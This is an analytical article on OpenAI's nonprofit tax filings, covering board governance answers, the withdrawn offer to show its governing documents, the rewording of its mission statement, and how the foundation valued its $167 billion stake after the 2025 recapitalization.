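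The dates given for Altman's dismissal do not match the public record. OpenAI listed him as chief executive through November 19, two days after the board announced his removal. Shear's term follows immediately, which leaves out Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive on November 17. Part VII does not list her at all, although it should include anyone who served as an officer during the year.

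Shear received $3,720, exactly three weeks' pay at $1,240, California's minimum weekly salary in 2023 for a full-time employee exempt from overtime rules. His ten days in the job fell in three different calendar weeks, if the week starts on a Monday. OpenAI reported that he worked 40 hours a week for the charity and none for its companies, and that Altman, in the same job, worked five hours for the charity and 35 for related organizations. The job is unlikely to have changed so much for ten days, so the difference in hours probably reflects which entity's payroll Shear was on.

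OpenAI also answered "No" when asked whether anyone listed on the form had received a severance payment, which gives a little information about the terms on which people left.

The filing does not disclose why the board dismissed Altman, how each director voted or what the directors agreed to in exchange for his return. OpenAI reported that the board had documented its meetings and decisions at the time, so minutes should exist, but the form does not make them public. The law firm WilmerHale finished an investigation of the dismissal in March 2024, eight months before Altman signed the filing. OpenAI did not mention the investigation in the filing, and no question on the form required it to.

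The crisis also left the board with the highest share of independent directors in the table. All three directors were independent at the end of 2023, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had left the board. But the board had just reversed its most important decision under pressure from staff and investors, and a count of directors' financial ties cannot measure that kind of pressure.

### Do the answers predict anything?

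The IRS's *2008 Form 990 Core (Parts VI) Instructions* (2008) reflect a theory that good governance goes with good behavior. The legal scholar James Fishman, in *Stealth Preemption* (2010), criticized the IRS for moving into governance, a field that had belonged to state law.

Research on ordinary charities gives the theory some support. *The Effect of Nonprofit Governance on Donations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015) found that charities reporting better governance on the redesigned form tended to receive more in donations. *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (2017), by the same researchers, found that charities with stronger governance were less likely to report an "asset diversion", the form's term for theft and other unauthorized uses of a charity's property. Independent audits were among the features associated with lower risk.

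Both findings are correlations, so the written policies may not have caused either result. A careful manager may adopt such policies and also attract donors and prevent theft. The second study also relies on charities to report their own diversions, and a badly run charity may fail to notice them.

There are further reasons not to apply these results to OpenAI. Its nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions in 2024, so donors had almost no power to reward or punish it. OpenAI answered "No" to the question about significant asset diversions for 2020, 2023 and 2024, but critics worried less about theft than about the board approving a transfer of value or control to investors. A transaction that the board has properly authorized does not count as a diversion, even if the charity gets a bad price.

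Researchers who work with thousands of returns usually rely on the checkbox answers, since the explanations on Schedule O are much harder to turn into data. This can produce misleading results. A dataset built from the checkboxes would show that OpenAI had a written joint-venture policy in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2020, although OpenAI wrote in all three years that it had none.

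## The withdrawn offer to show governing documents

For years OpenAI's nonprofit told the IRS that its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements were available on request. When the technology magazine WIRED asked for them after the board crisis of November 2023, OpenAI said its policy had changed and supplied only a narrow financial statement. OpenAI withdrew the offer in its next return. The law allowed it to refuse, but the documents could have filled several gaps in Part VI.

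### Line 19 and OpenAI's answers

Two lines near the end of Part VI deal with public access. Line 18 asks how the charity made available the documents that federal law requires it to show. Line 19 asks whether, and how, it made three others available during the tax year:

- its governing documents, mainly the certificate of incorporation and the bylaws
- its conflict-of-interest policy
- its financial statements.

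Siviq, a website that summarizes nonprofit returns, quotes OpenAI's answer for 2016 as "Documents available upon request." OpenAI's Schedule O for 2018 has the same sentence, and Siviq quotes it again for 2020. OpenAI repeated it for 2021 and 2022.

For 2023, OpenAI changed its answer to "No documents available to the public except as required by law," and it repeated that answer for 2024. The IRS suggests the first six words as a stock answer for charities that showed nobody these documents.

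The change looks deliberate because OpenAI replaced its answer for line 19 on the 2023 Schedule O but kept its old sentence about the secretary's yearly reminder of the conflict policy. Altman signed that return in November 2024, about ten months after WIRED's story.

### WIRED's request and OpenAI's explanation

WIRED published its story in January 2024. According to Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024), OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix indicated that the policy had changed since 2022 to match an industry standard of not distributing internal documents.

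That date is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's return for 2022, which still listed the documents as available upon request. OpenAI had asked for an extension to November 15, 2023, so it probably filed the return only weeks or months before WIRED asked for the documents. OpenAI also stated in the return that its board had reviewed and approved the full form.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI changed its policy late in 2022, after the documents had been available for most of the year, or if Felix meant from the end of 2022 onward. But OpenAI had used the same four words since 2016, so the most likely explanation is that whoever prepared the return copied the previous year's answer without checking whether it was still true.

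The appeal to industry standards is only partly convincing. DailyAI agrees that it is unusual to make such documents public. But many charities give the same "upon request" answer on line 19, and private technology companies are a poor comparison because the documents belonged to a charity.

OpenAI did supply a financial statement, but it was of little use if it covered only the nonprofit, whose income and spending were already public in Form 990. Consolidated statements would also have covered the business.

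### What the papers could have shown

A conflict-of-interest policy usually sets out which interests people must disclose, who decides whether a conflict exists, and whether the person with the conflict must leave the room for the vote. The most useful detail in OpenAI's policy would have been whether it covered OpenAI's companies. If so, it might have required Altman to disclose an investment in a company that did business with an OpenAI subsidiary, or to get the board's approval first. It might also have covered arrangements such as his legal ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund.

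However, a policy contains only rules, so it would not have shown what Altman had disclosed, whether the board had enforced them, or why the directors dismissed him.

The bylaws might have been more informative about the crisis. Bylaws commonly state how much notice directors must receive before a meeting and how many votes it takes to remove a director. OpenAI's could also have explained its conflicting answers about whether it had members.

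### OpenResearch and UBI Charitable

In a second story, WIRED found that two other nonprofits linked to Altman had also withdrawn offers to show their governing documents. One was OpenResearch, formerly YC Research, which is best known for a large study of unconditional cash payments. The other was UBI Charitable, a basic income charity that received $10 million from OpenAI's nonprofit in 2020.

The ties between OpenResearch and OpenAI go back to their first returns. ProPublica's *Open Research Lab Inc* lists Altman as a director of OpenResearch in every year from 2016 to 2024, and Chris Clark, OpenAI's secretary and treasurer, as one of its leaders throughout. The pay figures also identify the unnamed related organization in OpenAI's early returns:

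| Person and year | Paid by OpenAI's nonprofit | Paid by OpenResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, 2016 | $40,942 | $164,871 |
| Clark, 2017 | $187,500 | $150,000 |
| David Lansky, 2017 | $173,397 | $52,019 |

Each organization reported the other's payments to these men as coming from a related organization, and the amounts match to the dollar.

OpenAI later stopped treating OpenResearch as related, naming no related tax-exempt organization on Schedule R for 2022 or 2023. This may have been a mistake. OpenResearch's listed directors from 2021 to 2023, excluding staff with titles such as "research director", were Altman, Clark and Patrick Scaglia. If these three made up the whole board, people who ran OpenAI's nonprofit held two of the three seats, which would meet the form's test for control of one nonprofit by another. OpenResearch's bylaws and a full list of its board would help to show whether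 OpenAI should have listed it on Schedule R.

OpenResearch's financial statements would have been useful too. At the end of 2023 it owed $15.0 million and had $3.5 million in assets. A year later it owed $32,235, after reporting $18.2 million in contributions for 2024. This suggests that a lender forgave the debt and OpenResearch counted it as a contribution.

ProPublica marks OpenResearch's returns for 2016 to 2023 as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions, so the lender may have been an insider. Schedule L should list any insider who lent money, but the notes to the financial statements would normally include more detail about the terms.

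### Whether the old answer bound OpenAI

On line 19, a charity reports what it did during a past year, although press coverage described OpenAI's old answer as a pledge. An accurate answer for 2021 does not oblige the charity to show anyone its bylaws in 2024. A journalist who relied on the answer would also struggle to enforce it as a contract, because the journalist gave OpenAI nothing in return.

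Federal disclosure law does not cover everything on line 19, but state law can require more. California generally requires charities with revenue of at least $2 million to have their accounts audited and make the audited statements available to the public. OpenAI's nonprofit passed that threshold in 2023, with revenue of $5.4 million, but not in 2022 or 2024. The phrase "except as required by law" may therefore cover more in some years than in others, and OpenAI did not say which documents it meant.

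A false answer on Form 990 differs from a broken promise because the officer who signs the form declares under penalties of perjury that it is true "to the best of my knowledge and belief". To convict someone of filing a false return, prosecutors must prove that the person acted willfully and that the false statement was material. Both would be difficult to prove here, because an answer copied from the previous year suggests carelessness, and line 19 affects neither the tax a charity owes nor its right to exemption.

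The civil penalty for an incorrect return would also have been small, at most 5% of the year's gross receipts, or about $2,224 for 2022.

The 2022 answer may not have been false. If nobody asked for the documents that year, OpenAI never had to decide whether to hand them over. The best evidence against the answer is OpenAI's statement that its policy had changed since 2022.

State attorneys general supervise charities and, unlike the public, can demand their internal records. OpenAI lists California and Delaware as the states where it must file a copy of Form 990. Either state's attorney general could have obtained the conflict policy regardless of what OpenAI wrote on line 19.

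### What OpenAI told the IRS in its exemption application

Federal law makes the exemption application, Form 1023, public, so OpenAI could not withhold it in the same way. The form asks about a conflict-of-interest policy, so an applicant that already had one may have attached it.

In October 2024, the Associated Press reported on OpenAI's application. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the IRS that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment" and that it intended to make its research freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis.

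OpenAI also described regularly sharing its research with the public as central to its mission, and said it would release software under open-source licenses. It intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. These plans are compatible, because the owner of a program can let everyone use and modify it while keeping the copyright.

By 2024 OpenAI was selling access to models it had not open-sourced. Its spokesperson, whom ABC News identifies as Bourgeois, said the best way to achieve its mission was to develop products, many of them free, that help people solve problems. She added that commercial partnerships had helped.

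This defends the change of plan and does not dispute that the plan changed. The application does not prove that OpenAI misled the IRS, since OpenAI could have meant the plan in 2016 and found it impractical three years later. But the application carries more legal weight than an answer on line 19, because the IRS grants an exemption based on the facts in the application. A charity may lose the right to rely on that decision if its purposes or methods later change in a way inconsistent with exemption. Selling products is not automatically inconsistent with exemption, particularly if a taxable subsidiary does the selling.

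The statement about intellectual property may matter more. In its 2020 filing with California, OpenAI reported that the charity had contributed intangible assets to OpenAI LP. If these included software or research from before 2019, the charity gave up direct ownership of property it had told the IRS it intended to keep. Work that the partnership's staff did after the move is different, because the charity did not develop it.

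### Documents that came out by other routes

Some of the documents that OpenAI declined to provide were already publicly available. Delaware supplies copies of any corporation's certificate of incorporation, although companies do not file their bylaws with the state.

California requires charities to register with its attorney general and to attach their founding documents. The attorney general's office stamped OpenAI's registration form as received on August 28, 2017 (OpenAI, 2017). The writer Gwern Branwen hosts a copy of the filing under a title that identifies it as OpenAI's bylaws. Even a complete set of founding documents from 2017 would predate the capped-profit structure, so it could not show which rules applied in November 2023.

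Part of the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company, a more important document, also became public. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes the agreement's clause putting the mission ahead of profit and argues that it created a legally binding duty for the company's management. OpenAI could have answered line 19 fully and still kept the agreement private, because the line covers only the filing organization's own governing documents.

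In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) also wrote to Altman, requesting information on OpenAI's policies and procedures for identifying or preventing conflicts of interest. The committee wanted to ensure that nobody diverts charitable funds to inflate the value of companies in which an executive or director has an interest. Unlike a journalist, the committee can issue a subpoena if OpenAI refuses.

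## The changing mission statement

OpenAI's nonprofit states its mission in Parts I and III of Form 990. From 2016 to 2023, the statement always included a commitment to safe AI and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 return, OpenAI replaced the statement with a single sentence that contains neither. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, argued in February 2026 that the change put profit ahead of safety, and his reading spread widely. However, the new sentence had been in the charity's certificate of incorporation since at least April 2020.

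### Six versions in nine returns

For *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted the text from all nine returns and stored it as successive revisions of one file so that readers could see each edit. The table is based on his comparison and the returns.

| Returns | Stated aim | Words about safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Pledge to share openly |
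|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | "advance digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes | Yes |
| 2018, 2019 | Same | Same | Yes | No |
| 2020 | Same, without "as a whole" | Same | Yes | No |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes | No |
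| 2022, 2023 | Same, but AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Same, plus "safely" | Yes | No |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | No | No |

The first deletion was the pledge to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It was in the 2016 and 2017 returns but not in the 2018 return, which OpenAI signed in November 2019, after it had announced its capped-profit partnership. OpenAI had already predicted in its April 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. Even so, the deletion fits badly with the charity's exemption application, in which OpenAI had called regular sharing of research central to its mission, according to an Associated Press story in The Columbian.

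In 2021 OpenAI changed its stated mission from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself. It called this "the companys goal", an odd phrase in a charity's return. By then, companies controlled by the charity were doing nearly all of the research.

The tax year of a return is a poor guide to when OpenAI chose the wording of its mission statement. OpenAI had until November 15, 2023, with an extension, to file its 2022 return, so "safely" probably entered the text during 2023. Sam Altman signed the 2024 return on November 17, 2025, 20 days after the recapitalization. The new wording in that return is therefore evidence of how OpenAI wanted to describe the charity in late 2025, and it does not show that the mission changed in 2024.

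### Ebrahim's argument

Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, published his essay in The Conversation. His school republished it as *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. He argued that the deletions "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now ranks its profits above the safety of its products. He based this on more than the wording:

- The change coincided with a restructuring meant to attract investors.
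- OpenAI was facing lawsuits that alleged wrongful death, assisted suicide and psychological manipulation by its products.
- The technology newsletter Platformer had reported that OpenAI disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

Ebrahim also argued that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if the missions of the charity and its company do not mention it. All but one of the directors at the time sat on both boards, so they would largely be overseeing themselves. He blamed OpenAI's board for abandoning a mission of safety, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware for allowing it.

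He also acknowledged that OpenAI's website still described safety as part of achieving the mission, and that the agreement with California gave a safety committee of the charity's board the power to stop a product release.

Some of Ebrahim's reasoning about control is weaker. He wrote that the charity, with a 26% stake, had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control over the company. But he also noted that the charity appoints every member of the company's board, and a minority shareholder with that power can have full control. The charity also had not owned the whole business before the recapitalization.

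### How the story spread

Other outlets reprinted the essay, for example as The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). Fortune published its own article, Gioino (2026), *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, which repeated Ebrahim's argument and listed the wording of each return. It is right that the 2024 line dropped all mention of safety, but several of its other claims are wrong:

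- **"Safely" in every earlier filing:** The word appears in the mission lines for 2022 and 2023 only. The 2020 line, for example, has "safe AI technology" instead.
- **Six changes:** Fortune's own list contains six versions, which means five changes.
- **The last return as an exempt organization:** The charity kept its exemption and its duty to file. The New York Times later obtained a tax filing with the charity's figures for the end of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.
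- **Who noticed first:** Fortune credited Ebrahim with being the first to notice the change. Ebrahim himself wrote that it had gone largely unreported "outside highly specialized outlets", which implies that someone had reported it before him.

The first error matters most because it makes "safely" look like a founding commitment, when OpenAI used the word in only two of nine mission lines. The third error is to confuse the charity with its company.

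### An older sentence

OpenAI's Charter gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The 2024 mission line uses the same wording but omits the definition. OpenAI listed the Charter's release among its achievements in the 2018 return, but kept a different mission line in that return and the next five.

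Some of the Charter's wording also appeared in the returns before 2024. In its account of its 2020 activities, OpenAI described its mission as "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity". The official mission line on the same page was about advancing "digital intelligence". OpenAI was evidently using two descriptions of its mission at once, with the older one in the mission line.

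OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015), which the Delaware secretary of state received on December 8, 2015, gave the charity's specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It also said the charity would seek to open-source that technology "when applicable". OpenAI later replaced this purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the amended certificate of April 23, 2020, under which the charity exists "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and not for anyone's private gain.

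The mission lines for 2020 to 2023 differed from the mission in the charity's own certificate, and the 2024 line matched it. This weakens the claim that OpenAI abandoned a safety mission in 2025. A desire for consistency may also explain the edit, since lawyers who had just negotiated the recapitalization with two attorneys general had good reason to use the same mission in every document.

Some of OpenAI's critics considered the sentence a strong protection. Not For Private Gain relied on it to oppose the restructuring, arguing that OpenAI was trying to build AGI but that "building AGI is not its mission". On this reading, the 2024 line could be more demanding than the one it replaced. A charity that must "ensure" a good outcome for everyone might have to slow its own company down, which it would have less reason to do if its mission were to "build" AI.

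The sentence is also vaguer. It gives no standard for deciding whether a product is safe enough, and people who disagree on most AI policy questions could endorse it.

### The certificate after October 2025

OpenAI does not seem to have changed the charity's purpose in the recapitalization. If the certificate already contained the wording of the rewritten mission line, that would explain why the 2024 return lists only a new name as a change to the governing documents.

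Statements from the time also point to continuity. On the day of the recapitalization, Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, described the charity's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". OpenAI's page *Our structure* has the same sentence without that phrase. The longer version matters because Delaware's attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries, which the state takes to be all of humanity. If she regards safe development as part of the mission, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the shorter wording released it from that duty.

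The new company adopted the mission too. The attorneys general required its certificate to make the charity's mission its public benefit goal, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had not committed to this in its original proposal. Under the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues.

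That rule addresses part of Ebrahim's argument about accountability, since it gives safety decisions a special status that a mission line could not. But it has directors consider only the mission, which doesn't mention safety. A director following the rule could argue for delaying a risky model because harm to people is the opposite of a benefit, or for releasing it because delay would deprive humanity of medicines and cheaper services.

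Ebrahim noted that it was unclear whether California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, knew about the removal of "safely". Bonta could not have learned of it from the signed return before he reached the agreement with OpenAI, because Altman signed about three weeks later. The attorneys general were working with the certificate's version of the mission, so they had no particular reason to think a word had been deleted.

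### How much legal weight the line has

To qualify under section 501(c)(3), a charity must pass an organizational test, based on whether its founding document limits it to exempt purposes, and an operational test, based on what it actually does. The mission line decides neither test, but the IRS could use it as evidence about the charity's activities. Willison was therefore partly right when he wrote that the line has "actual legal weight", because the IRS can use it to judge whether the charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its exemption.

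Neither test requires an AI charity to promise safety or to renounce financial return, so deleting those words does not in itself endanger the exemption. An unsafe product or an unfair deal with investors could cause legal trouble whatever the charity wrote in Part III.

The purposes clause in the certificate has much more force. It defines what the directors may use the charity's assets for, and an attorney general can sue if they depart from it. The rules for changing the two texts also differ:

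- **Mission line:** Under the IRS's instructions, the board should have adopted the wording in Part III, but the form does not require a date or a copy of the resolution. Nobody outside the charity has to approve a change.
- **Purposes clause:** Under Delaware law, a majority of a nonprofit corporation's board must vote for an amendment, and the charity must file it with the state. The certificate can also require a vote of the members. At OpenAI the members and the directors were the same people, so a second vote would have added little.

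Even if a nonprofit validly amends its purposes, donations it received earlier may still be tied to the original ones, because charity law generally requires assets to be used for the purposes for which donors gave them.

The mission line in the 2024 return matches a document that the board must have approved in 2020. If the board never adopted the longer statements in the 2020 to 2023 returns, then those returns broke the Part III instruction, and the 2024 return did not. OpenAI may have had a separate board-approved mission statement, but the returns do not identify one.

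### Safety and profit elsewhere in the returns

OpenAI removed four commitments from the mission line in 2024, but kept weaker or similar wording for most of them elsewhere in the same return.

| Words removed | Mission lines that had them | Nearest wording left in the 2024 return |
|---|---|---|
| "safely" | 2022, 2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity", in the account of activities |
| "safe AI technology" | 2016 to 2023 | "safe, effective, and productive" AI, in the same account |
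| Benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | 2016 to 2023 | Benefits "widely available and broadly beneficial", in the same account |
| "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | 2016 to 2023 | Subsidiaries must put the charity's purposes ahead of maximizing profits, on Schedule O |

OpenAI used the remaining "safely" in explaining why the charity had formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, so it wrote that sentence for the new return rather than copying it from an earlier one.

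Word counts suggest that the mission line is a poor guide to the rest of a return. OpenAI's account of its activities for 2020 did not use "safe", "safely" or "safety", although the mission line that year included the phrase "safe AI technology". The account used these words three times for 2023 and 11 times for 2024, the year OpenAI removed them from the mission line. But a charity also chooses the wording of its account of activities, and OpenAI had more reason to stress safety once regulators were examining it.

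Losing the phrase about financial return matters more than losing "safely". The phrase appeared in eight mission lines, compared with two for "safely", and the wording on Schedule O is a weaker substitute because a company can put a charity's purposes first and still be under pressure to earn money for investors.

OpenAI had begun to drop this kind of language a year earlier. In its account of activities for 2022, OpenAI wrote that its related organizations had to follow "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", and that they did so "unencumbered by profit incentives". In the 2023 return, which Altman signed in November 2024, OpenAI kept the statement that these organizations were legally bound to pursue the mission but cut both phrases. Neither Ebrahim nor Fortune mentioned this edit, which came almost a year before the recapitalization. It supports Ebrahim's view that OpenAI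 was backing away from its older language about profit.

OpenAI's mission statement became more accurate when it dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," which had long been a doubtful description of the organization. Microsoft put $1 billion into the for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and more than $13 billion by 2024, in return for a share of future profits, and OpenAI kept the phrase throughout that period. The charity itself may not have needed to generate a return, but the business that did nearly all of the work had investors to satisfy.

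### OpenAI's explanation

According to Fortune, OpenAI addressed the changes when it announced the restructuring, saying that it had "rephrased" its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity." Neither Fortune nor Ebrahim quotes a reply from OpenAI about the 2024 return.

The passage seems to be about a much earlier change. In it, OpenAI said it had planned to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world", wording it used when it announced OpenAI LP in 2019. The passage explains why OpenAI adopted the Charter's version of the mission, but not why the returns kept the older version for so long or why OpenAI replaced it.

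OpenAI would probably answer Ebrahim that the mission is the goal and building safe AGI is a way to reach it. On that view, safety belongs in the plan and need not appear in the mission. But a company can revise a plan more easily than it can change the purpose in its charity's certificate of incorporation.

### From wording to conduct

The 2024 mission line is good evidence that OpenAI chose, in a filing Altman signed, to describe the charity without mentioning safety or freedom from financial pressure. If OpenAI had wanted to emphasize either, it could have added a few words to the certificate's sentence, as Delaware did.

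The deletion of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement is poor evidence that its conduct became less safe. If deleting the word showed a decline, adding it to the 2022 return should have shown an improvement, and nobody has argued that it did. The charity's spending also moved toward safety, with almost two-thirds of its 2024 grant money going to research on controlling advanced AI, although those grants are too small to reveal much about the company's priorities.

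Evidence of conduct would have to come from decisions, such as which releases the safety committee delayed, how much computing power safety teams received, and how the company responded when a safety concern threatened revenue. Ebrahim's point about the disbanded team is evidence of this kind, although a company can disband a team and move the team's work elsewhere.

The restructuring agreements created one new source of evidence by requiring OpenAI's company to publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), the first report was still due in September 2026, and much of the information needed to judge whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission was not public.

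## The 2025 return and the charity's $167 billion in assets

In the first return it filed after the recapitalization, the OpenAI Foundation reported about $14 million in assets at the start of 2025 and about $167 billion at the end. The New York Times obtained the return and described it in early December 2026. Almost all of the $167 billion is an interest in OpenAI's business, which the charity had recorded at zero on its 2024 balance sheet. The new figure is therefore a far better guide to what the charity owns, but the increase does not measure how much richer the charity became during the year.

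EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the total into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. *OpenAI Foundation* (Νιάκα, 2026), a Greek news report that draws on the Times, calls the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. The foundation's assets are nearly twice the Gates Foundation's $86 billion.

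### The terms of the recapitalization

When the deal closed on October 28, 2025, the foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. All own ordinary stock that gains or loses value in proportion. The foundation can now share in the profits before investors reach a cap, but it has given up its right to everything above the cap.

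The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy more shares at a set price. The warrant pays off only if OpenAI Group's share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the foundation receives.

The foundation alone holds special voting rights that let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time, so its power over the company does not depend on its 26% stake. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists this exclusive power among the commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. OpenAI also agreed to give the foundation continued access to the company's research and intellectual property, and to notify Jennings before any major change in governance.

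At closing, every director of the foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that within a year the foundation had to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), one of the three aims of Jennings's review was fair financial treatment of the charity, and she hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her. OpenAI says its nonprofit's directors also had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. This is reasonable evidence that people with relevant expertise examined the price, but most of those directors would also govern the company on the other side of the deal.

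### Why one return showed nothing and the next $167 billion

At the end of 2024 the charity had a small investment interest in OpenAI's partnerships and a right to all profits above the caps. It could record both at little or no value because the assets it had given in exchange for them had low recorded values. In October 2025 it exchanged them for stock and a warrant, which are much easier to value because other investors buy and sell the same stock.

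The foundation seems to have valued its stock at year-end market value rather than at cost, the other method that Form 990 allows. If it had used the cost on the day of the exchange, it would probably have reported the $130 billion that OpenAI announced at the time, rather than $140.2 billion, on its balance sheet.

A reader with the full return could find out how the foundation accounted for the change. Schedule D requires it to state the valuation method for any investment in this category that makes up at least 5% of its assets. Part XI, which reconciles net assets at the start and end of the year, has a separate line for each of the likely treatments:

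- **Revenue:** The foundation treated the exchange as a sale of its old interest and recorded a gain.
- **Unrealized gains on investments:** It kept treating the interest as the same investment and raised the value.
- **Prior period adjustments:** It concluded that its earlier balance sheets had been wrong.
- **Other changes:** It used some other treatment, which it must explain on Schedule O.

An entry under prior period adjustments would be the most revealing, because it would mean that OpenAI itself no longer defended the zero. With an entry under any of the other three, the earlier returns could still have followed the rules.

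### How much of the increase was a gain

The increase on the balance sheet reflects three changes. The charity put a value on something it already owned, it exchanged one set of rights for another, and OpenAI's business became more valuable, with investors' valuations rising from $157 billion in October 2024 to about $500 billion a year later.

Only the last of these is clearly a gain in wealth, and readers cannot calculate it from the return because the charity never published a value for its old rights. The charity gained if those rights were worth $100 billion just before the exchange and lost if they were worth $200 billion, but its balance sheet would show the same increase in either case.

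A simplified example shows why the old rights are so hard to compare with the new ones. Suppose that the caps on all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the company paid out its whole value at once. Leaving aside the warrant and the small investment interest, the charity would have received these amounts:

| Value paid out | Old right to everything above the caps | New 26% stake |
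|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The old right pays more once the company's value exceeds about 1.35 times the total of the caps (the total divided by 0.74). The charity therefore gave up some of its return if the company does extremely well in exchange for a much better return if it does moderately well. This could be a sensible trade for a charity that might otherwise have received nothing for decades, but it is a worse one if the caps were meant to stop private investors from keeping most of an extraordinary fortune.

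The warrant restores part of what the charity gave up, but only if the company's value rises very high. If the company issued no new shares, a tenfold rise in the share price would take its value from $500 billion to $5 trillion. In the example, the charity's old right becomes worth more than its stake long before the company reaches that value.

The foundation now reports the warrant as worth $26.8 billion, although the warrant, like the charity's old right to profits above the caps, had no liquidation value at the start. This is also the best available evidence against reading the earlier zeros as estimates of value.

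### Checking the value of the stake

The two published figures for the stake imply these values for the whole company:

- **At closing:** $130 billion ÷ 0.26 = $500 billion.
- **At the end of 2025:** $140.2 billion ÷ 0.26 = about $539 billion.

The foundation's $140.2 billion stake implies that the company was worth about 8% more at the end of the year than the $500 billion of two months earlier. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because a holding of 25.5% to 26.5% would put the company's value between $529 billion and $550 billion. The foundation would have needed a 28% holding for its stake to be worth $140.2 billion at a company value of $500 billion. Either the company's estimated value rose or the foundation used a different appraisal method from the one behind OpenAI's announcement.

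The $167 billion includes $26.8 billion for shares that the foundation does not have yet and may never receive, so dividing the full amount by $539 billion would overstate its ownership of the company at 31%. Νιάκα likewise notes that the 26% excludes the share rights.

The warrant's value is also much less certain than the stock's. Investors trade OpenAI's stock privately, but there is no comparable market for a 15-year right to buy that stock at ten times the price, so the foundation needed a model to value it. The usual models depend heavily on volatility, which is how much the share price is likely to swing.

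For example, the Black–Scholes formula, the standard method for pricing options, can value a right to buy one share in 15 years at ten times today's price. With an interest rate of 4.5% and no dividends, the right is worth about 22% of today's share price if annual volatility is 40%, and about 52% if it is 60%. Both volatilities are plausible for a young technology company, so two competent appraisers could easily disagree by a factor of two.

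These figures were almost a year old when they became public. OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, and 26% of that would be $221.5 billion. But the foundation's share may have fallen below 26%, because issuing stock to raise money dilutes existing owners. A 2026 article, *Is OpenAI’s new foundation a $180 billion distraction?*, values the foundation at about $180 billion. That is 21% of $852 billion, so the estimate either reflects dilution or uses an earlier valuation.

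### What the figure leaves out

If the foundation valued its stock at the same price as everyone else's, the $167 billion includes nothing for control. Buyers normally pay more per share for a controlling stake than for a small holding, a difference called a control premium. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, estimated in October 2024 that the premium for OpenAI was at least $30 billion, according to The Markup (2025). Thirty billion dollars was 19% of the company's valuation that month.

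Weissman made his estimate when OpenAI was considering a plan to end the nonprofit's control, and he wanted the charity to receive full payment for giving it up. The nonprofit kept control under the final terms, so nobody owed it that payment. The $30 billion is therefore best read as a rough estimate of what that control is worth, which the foundation does not count among its assets. Control would be hard to sell, since a sale would undo the arrangement that two attorneys general had just approved.

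Weissman has also called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, in San Jose Inside, quotes experts and advocates who similarly described several ways the company could end up making the decisions. Weissman's two views are compatible, because a buyer would pay for the legal right to replace the board whether or not the current holder had ever used it. But a dollar value for control would be weak evidence about governance, because it would measure an owner's powers and not how the nonprofit has used them, which is the critics' complaint.

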